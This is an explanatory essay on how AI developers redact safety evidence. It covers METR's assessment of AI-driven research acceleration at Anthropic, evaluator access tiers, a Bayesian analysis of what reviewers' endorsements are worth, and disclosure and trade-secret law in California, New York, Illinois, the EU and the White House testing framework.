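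Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended on the missing material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Every redaction that mattered to the conclusions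 appears in that table or is described elsewhere in the report, although METR found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than it should for a question this important.

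Readers can still infer that the redacted evidence did not lead METR to a very different number, because the public benchmark estimate is 1.9 and METR's overall judgment is about 2. The redacted evidence may have made METR much more confident in that number. A reader who had only the public evidence and took the figure of 1.4 seriously could reasonably think that Anthropic had sped up only a little.

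Some of the evidence that stayed in the report is weak. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which employees using the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR thought such answers were hard to interpret. If the withheld evidence was stronger, a reader who judged the report by these polls would underestimate the case for acceleration and have no way to discover the mistake.

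The redactions are a bigger problem for METR's forecast. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, as thezvi complained. METR also admitted that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its latest view. Readers know less than METR did at any of those stages, so they cannot tell whether one more document would have changed its view again.

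### The private version of the August risk report

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

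The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", could have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would probably imagine something like 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

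METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The difference mattered to Anthropic's own policy.

METR's correction is probably the best evidence so far that checking redactions works. Outsiders could not have known that the public wording was misleading, and METR could correct it without publishing the confidential report. Still, readers had the misleading version for about three months.

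### Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Anthropic described its redactions to the November report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who had acknowledged redacting a lot, gave a fuller defence on the day METR published, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would risk giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still weighing it. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

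There is a serious argument for withholding evidence. Suppose Anthropic had found a way to let AI agents run most of its training experiments without supervision. If it published the method as evidence of acceleration, other developers could copy it within weeks, and some of them might have weaker safeguards. Publishing it would also have been inconsistent with the call Anthropic's chief executive made in September for the industry to slow down.

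But the defence is weaker for evidence that Anthropic went faster than for evidence of how it did so. Chinen judges government secrets by whether an adversary could use a particular detail and how much protection would be lost by publishing it. A rival could use a training method, but would gain much less from a chart of internal progress with the names of the methods removed, although even that might show when a breakthrough happened. METR had already disclosed that the acceleration did not come from a faster increase in training compute, and that most of it probably came from using AI. Rivals therefore knew roughly what had caused the acceleration, and the remaining secrets were mostly about how to achieve it. Without seeing the redacted material, outsiders cannot say how many of the redactions would pass Chinen's test.

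McCandlish's argument also implies that the public would see the least evidence when the risk was greatest. The more AI accelerates research, the more valuable and dangerous an explanation of the acceleration becomes, so the developer has a stronger reason to withhold it. That secrecy may be justified for training methods, but then someone besides the developer and a single reviewer needs to read the withheld evidence. A second group with the same access could at least say whether it interpreted the evidence as METR did, without revealing the evidence to other developers.

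### Anthropic's three tiers of access

In October 2026, after difficult negotiations over what evaluators could publish, Anthropic set out more general terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

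| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks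 a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Boero (2026) adds in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team is walled off from METR's other projects. This should reassure Anthropic, since METR also works with its competitors. But it probably makes it harder for the team to ask colleagues who have seen another company's data whether Anthropic's numbers look normal.

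The November report did not fall under these terms. McCandlish said that the work behind it began well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. For that report, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, whereas the third tier limits it to the predefined categories. Whether METR could publish more under the new terms depends on how Anthropic defines those categories. The company gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. If the categories include both, Anthropic could probably have made many of the same redactions under the new terms.

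Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. CNA notes that experts have raised concerns about companies choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for their work.

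### How much a reviewer's endorsement is worth

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that the risk from a new model is low. A reviewer then reads the confidential evidence and endorses the developer's safety case. The endorsement should raise the reader's confidence more if the reviewer would rarely endorse a case that was wrong.

Call a case sound if the risk really is low. Imagine a strict reviewer who endorses 90% of sound cases and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 100 cases like this one, 70 are sound and the reviewer endorses 63 of them. The other 30 are unsound and the reviewer endorses 9. So 63 of the 72 endorsed cases are sound, and the reader should now be 87.5% confident that the risk is low. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

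(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 0.875

A lenient reviewer might endorse 95% of sound cases and 70% of unsound ones. The same calculation gives:

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.665 ÷ 0.875 = 0.76

The lenient reviewer's endorsement therefore raises the reader's confidence only from 70% to 76%. Although this reviewer is slightly better at recognising sound cases, the endorsement is weak evidence because the reviewer usually endorses unsound cases too.

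| Reviewer | Reader's confidence after an endorsement | Reader's confidence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 87.5% | 25% |
| Lenient | 76% | 28% |

If the lenient reviewer instead declines to endorse the case, the reader's confidence should fall to 28%, almost as far as it would after a refusal from the strict reviewer, so criticism from a reviewer with a reason to be friendly is worth taking very seriously.

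A reviewer who depends on a developer for access has such a reason. METR does not take payment for its assessments, and its *Updates* records that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive without any one company's goodwill. But it could not do this kind of work if developers stopped giving it access. The Hugging Face report shows that worry about losing access has already affected some decisions about what to publish.

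A reviewer might endorse an unsound case out of leniency or because they have seen too little evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. An independent reviewer who sees too little could be as unreliable as one who is afraid to offend. Close access reduces this problem but can make reviewers more dependent on the developer, since they have more to lose.

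METR's record suggests that it is not simply a lenient reviewer. It publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it employee-like access in October. In November it criticised the public version of the August report. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low in each of its reviews of the pilot report, the automated research sections and the August misalignment chapter. This agreement is consistent with the risk really being low, but also with a reviewer being willing to criticise a company's methods and reluctant to reject its conclusion.

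The record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because nobody knows of an unsound case that METR has had the chance to reject. The 30% and 70% in the example are therefore guesses for any real reviewer. One way to estimate the rate would be to plant a serious flaw in a realistic safety case and see how many reviewers find it.

The right to publish also affects what an endorsement is worth. Under Anthropic's first tier, a developer could in principle commission several reviews and approve only the favourable ones for publication. Suppose a developer asks three strict reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only their endorsements. At least one of them will endorse a sound case 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³) and an unsound one about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A reader who sees one endorsement and doesn't know about the other reviewers should be only 78% confident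 that the risk is low, which is little more than if a single lenient reviewer had endorsed the case.

Announcing each review in advance would largely solve this. Anthropic has said publicly that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, so people would notice if no review appeared. They might wrongly suspect a bad result if the review was only late, but that suspicion gives Anthropic a reason to let SecureBio publish.

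Publishing the evidence can make an endorsement more valuable too, because other people can catch what the reviewer missed. If outside critics exposed half of the unsound cases that the strict reviewer had endorsed, and never discredited a sound one, a reader who saw an endorsement survive their scrutiny could be about 93% confident instead of 87.5%:

0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.3 × 0.15) ≈ 0.93

Critics of the November report can judge its argument only from the evidence Anthropic left unredacted. They can debate whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better measure of acceleration because METR published both figures, but they can't assess the redacted bottleneck analysis, where METR was least confident.

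## Who decides what may be withheld

Developers and evaluators have so far settled most redactions by contract. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now also set rules, and all of them let the developer decide first what to keep from the public. How much a developer can gain from deciding first depends on what readers conclude when they see that something is missing.

### When silence counts as bad news

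In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed why a seller who can prove a product's quality will find it hard to stay silent. Buyers expect a seller with a good product to prove it, so they take silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose making a pathogen involves five difficult steps, and five developers each test how many a novice can complete with their model's help. Their results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the worst. Readers know these results but not which developer got which. Each developer must either publish its true result or redact it. If all five redact, readers assume that each has the average result, 3. The developers with 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average of the remaining three is now 4, so the developer with 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5, so the developer with 4 publishes. Only the developer with 5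 still redacts, and readers can infer its result.

The law would hardly need to limit redactions if AI companies faced readers like these. But the argument depends on the assumptions that readers know a result exists, that developers cannot lie, that publishing costs nothing and that readers are suspicious enough when a result is withheld. People are often too trusting. In laboratory experiments by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players guessed too generously about numbers that other players had withheld, so those who hid bad numbers benefited.

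Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad news even from suspicious investors if companies sometimes have an innocent reason to stay silent. In his model, managers may have no information to disclose, and investors cannot tell whether they have any. A redaction in a safety case can also have an innocent reason, because the missing number might help an attacker.

Imagine 100 developers, 20 with each result from 1 to 5. Half of each group have a genuine security reason to redact, whatever their result, and the other half can choose. The 50 who must redact have an average result of 3. Of those who can choose, the developers with 4 or 5 redact as well, which makes 70 redactions with an average result of:

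(50 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) ÷ 70 = 240 ÷ 70 ≈ 3.4

A developer that redacts a result of 5 now looks as if it had a 3.4. A developer with a 3 would look worse if it redacted, so it publishes. A developer with a 1 and a genuine reason for secrecy also looks as if it had a 3.4, so it would benefit if someone could confirm that its reason was genuine.

If only 10 of the 100 had a genuine reason, the average behind a redaction would rise to about 4.3, and developers with a 4 would publish. Narrower grounds for redaction therefore make hiding less useful. A trusted reviewer who could identify the necessary redactions would make it even less useful, because the other developers could no longer pass off their redactions as necessary and would face the same pressure to publish as in Milgrom's and Grossman's models.

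### The rules in four jurisdictions

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA archive of AI laws). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and almost the same redaction clause as SB 53. The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. A company that does not sign the code has to show that it complies by other means.

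| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| **What the public gets** | Safety framework, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results for each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of the yearly audit and a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
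| **What only the authority gets** | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The same | The same | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
| **Grounds for redaction** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, and sensitive commercial information |
| **Must the developer explain?** | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | The same | No express duty |
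| **Who can see the full text?** | Nobody outside has a set right to | Nobody, unless the state makes a new rule | An auditor the developer hires | The European AI Office |
| **Who can contest a cut?** | No set procedure, but the attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the law | The same | The same, and the auditor can report a violation | No set procedure for the public version, but the AI Office can compare it with the full one |

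None of these laws requires a developer to publish a safety case. The American laws require summaries of risk assessments, which could omit the argument connecting the results to the decision. A European model report is closer to a safety case. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Under the code, the AI Office receives such a justification and the public gets a high-level description.

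OpenAI uses the same framework for California and Europe, so the public in both places reads the same text, but a European official can ask what is missing. However, the code does not require the AI Office to tell the public whether a summary is fair, and the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Supporters of checked redactions want an independent reader and a public report on the redactions, and Europe provides only the reader.

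California's SB 53 requires the developer to describe "the character and justification" of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Readers would at least learn whether a company was claiming a trade secret or a danger to public safety, although they would have to trust the company's account. The attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary. An employee might provide that reason, since SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

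The threat of a state fine is fairly weak. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, and none of the three lets private citizens sue under its safety law. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the Act, 600 times California's limit. If the same company thinks there is a 5% chance that California would challenge an unjustified redaction and win, the expected state fine is at most $50,000, far less than the company might pay to avoid a week of bad headlines.

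### What changed in New York and Illinois

An earlier version of New York's law, as JD Supra describes it, required developers to send a copy of their safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Developers could redact that copy too, but the officials could ask for access to the unredacted text. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement gives officials no right to see the unredacted text.

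New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to ask for unredacted versions or to make developers publish more. New York's protection for redactions is therefore less settled than California's, even though the two states' redaction clauses are nearly identical.

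Illinois requires each large developer to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor gets every unredacted version of the published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that contains the redaction rule. An auditor who found that a developer had cited national security to remove an embarrassing test result would have grounds to report a violation.

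The developer then redacts the audit report, publishes it and sends the same version to the state. Officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions". So an auditor whom the company chose and paid can see more than the attorney general, who enforces the law. The law exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators thought the state might obtain some, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to hand them over.

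### A federal law that could override the states

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding these rules. The most important proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

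An earlier draft by the same two representatives would have overridden state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override would make it harmful on balance. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made a similar complaint about a three-year override at a panel in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

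On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version of the bill that would set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republicans hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

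The difference between the two versions matters for redactions. Suppose that in 2028 California let its attorney general overrule trade-secret claims. Under the July version, a developer could argue that this was a new obligation and that federal law blocked it. Under the November version, the rule would probably survive because it is more protective. A harder case is a state that might require developers to send full documents to officials but let them publish less, since people could reasonably disagree about whether that protects the public more. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

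### How trade secrets could defeat the laws

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Hattingh (2025) examined four state bills, including those that became SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He argued that their exemption for trade secrets was broad enough to defeat the bills' purpose. Information is a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. This definition could cover training data, computing power, research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a model has a particular ability.

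A company could therefore follow the law and still leave the public unable to judge a risk. Hattingh imagines a new, very efficient safety test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test. Readers would know that the model had passed a test but couldn't tell whether passing was good evidence of safety.

Companies can also redact material that only arguably qualifies. A court often decides whether something is a trade secret only after someone sues, and until then the company loses nothing by calling it one. In the terms of Dye's model, a broad exemption gives every developer a plausible innocent reason for silence, and without any check, readers never find out which developers had one.

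Hattingh proposed two remedies. One was a public-interest exception that would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company is managing it. Developers could still redact this information if publishing it would endanger public safety or national security. In the example of the efficient test, the company would have to explain enough for outsiders to judge the test, unless the explanation would also help an attacker.

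His other remedy was a procedure for challenging redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend itself and suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a revised version. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials contest secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

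California, New York and Illinois adopted neither the public-interest exception nor Hattingh's procedure, although the Illinois audit serves part of the procedure's purpose. Hattingh doubted the audits in the earlier bills because an auditor chosen by the developer, with much else to check, may lack the interest or expertise to dispute trade-secret claims. An Illinois auditor could catch an obviously false claim but might accept a doubtful one.

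### Monsanto's data and Philip Morris's ingredients

Hattingh considered the public-interest exception more urgent because adding it later could be unconstitutional, or at least expensive. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and publishing one can destroy its value.

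In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose data companies had submitted about their pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the law had promised companies confidentiality for data they marked as trade secrets. The Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking of property, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the agency would keep its promise. Data that Monsanto submitted after the law changed was not protected, because the company knew the agency might disclose it.

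The Court left the law standing because Monsanto could ask for compensation if a taking occurred. Hattingh writes, incorrectly, that the Court struck down part of the law. The case is therefore somewhat less threatening to AI legislation, since a government could still publish a secret if it was willing to pay. But a training method might be worth billions of dollars, and few states would pay that much.

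Philip Morris won a broader victory in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish if doing so might reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court blocked the law. As Hattingh explains, the court found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even though nobody had promised it, because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

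AI developers could make a similar argument. Suppose a state lets them withhold their testing methods as trade secrets from 2026 to 2030, then orders them to publish those methods. A developer could say that it invested in the methods while the law protected them. If the original law had included a public-interest exception, the developer would have had notice not to count on secrecy. New York may have given weaker notice by letting its new office consider additional publication requirements, but no court has decided whether that is enough.

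The decisions leave states several options. A state could apply a new rule only to information that developers create after the rule takes effect, as with Monsanto's later data. It could offer something in return for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits. It could also require developers to show the full text to officials who must keep it confidential, which reduces a secret's value much less than publication does. This last option would support Hattingh's procedure for checking redactions even where his public-interest exception faced legal problems.

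### The developers' case for strong protection

Companies also have good reasons to want secrecy. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on a test that finds dangerous abilities other tests miss. If it has to publish the method, its rivals get the test for nothing. The public gains when they use it, but the developer has less reason to pay for the next one. Governments could fund such research, or developers could share it through an industry body, but until one of these happens, a strict disclosure rule might lead to fewer good safety tests.

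A public-interest exception could also lead developers to write less detailed safety frameworks, since they have considerable freedom over what to include. If their lawyers expect a state to publish any detail that turns out to be important, they may advise staff to leave such details out. The full text would then be no more informative than today's redacted version, and regulators with access to the full text would learn less too.

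Sharing secrets with officials is also risky, because an office that held every leading developer's unredacted documents would be an obvious target for spies. California's legislature addressed part of this risk by exempting incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety. Trade groups warned that the audits required by Illinois's SB315 might expose sensitive systems, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*.

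These arguments are much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read documents on site, so it could let them require the same of a state inspector. An inspector might still be careless or later work for a competitor.

### Secret standards at the White House

The federal government has its own system for reviewing new models and keeps the standards secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

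The framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. So did a coalition from the left and right, according to Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

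Keeping the test questions secret would be easy to defend, since publishing them could help a company train its model to pass. But the government could publish how dangerous a model must be to fail, who decides and what happens next without revealing the questions. Because it keeps all of this secret, it doesn't meet Dennis Thompson's condition for justified secrecy, which is that citizens can debate the rule for keeping something secret even if they can't see what the rule protects.

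Secret standards also make a company's silence almost impossible to interpret. A developer that says nothing about a review may have declined to take part, passed, or failed and released the model anyway. Even a developer that comments publicly tells readers little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but readers could not tell from this what the government had tested or found.

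Stan reports that large companies had read the framework but that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. The large companies could therefore prepare for the tests and argue for changes, while smaller developers had to guess what the government wanted.

The government's own testing centre has become less open too. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, has stopped publishing its research, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by Head Topics). Some critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money, which it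 needs, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.
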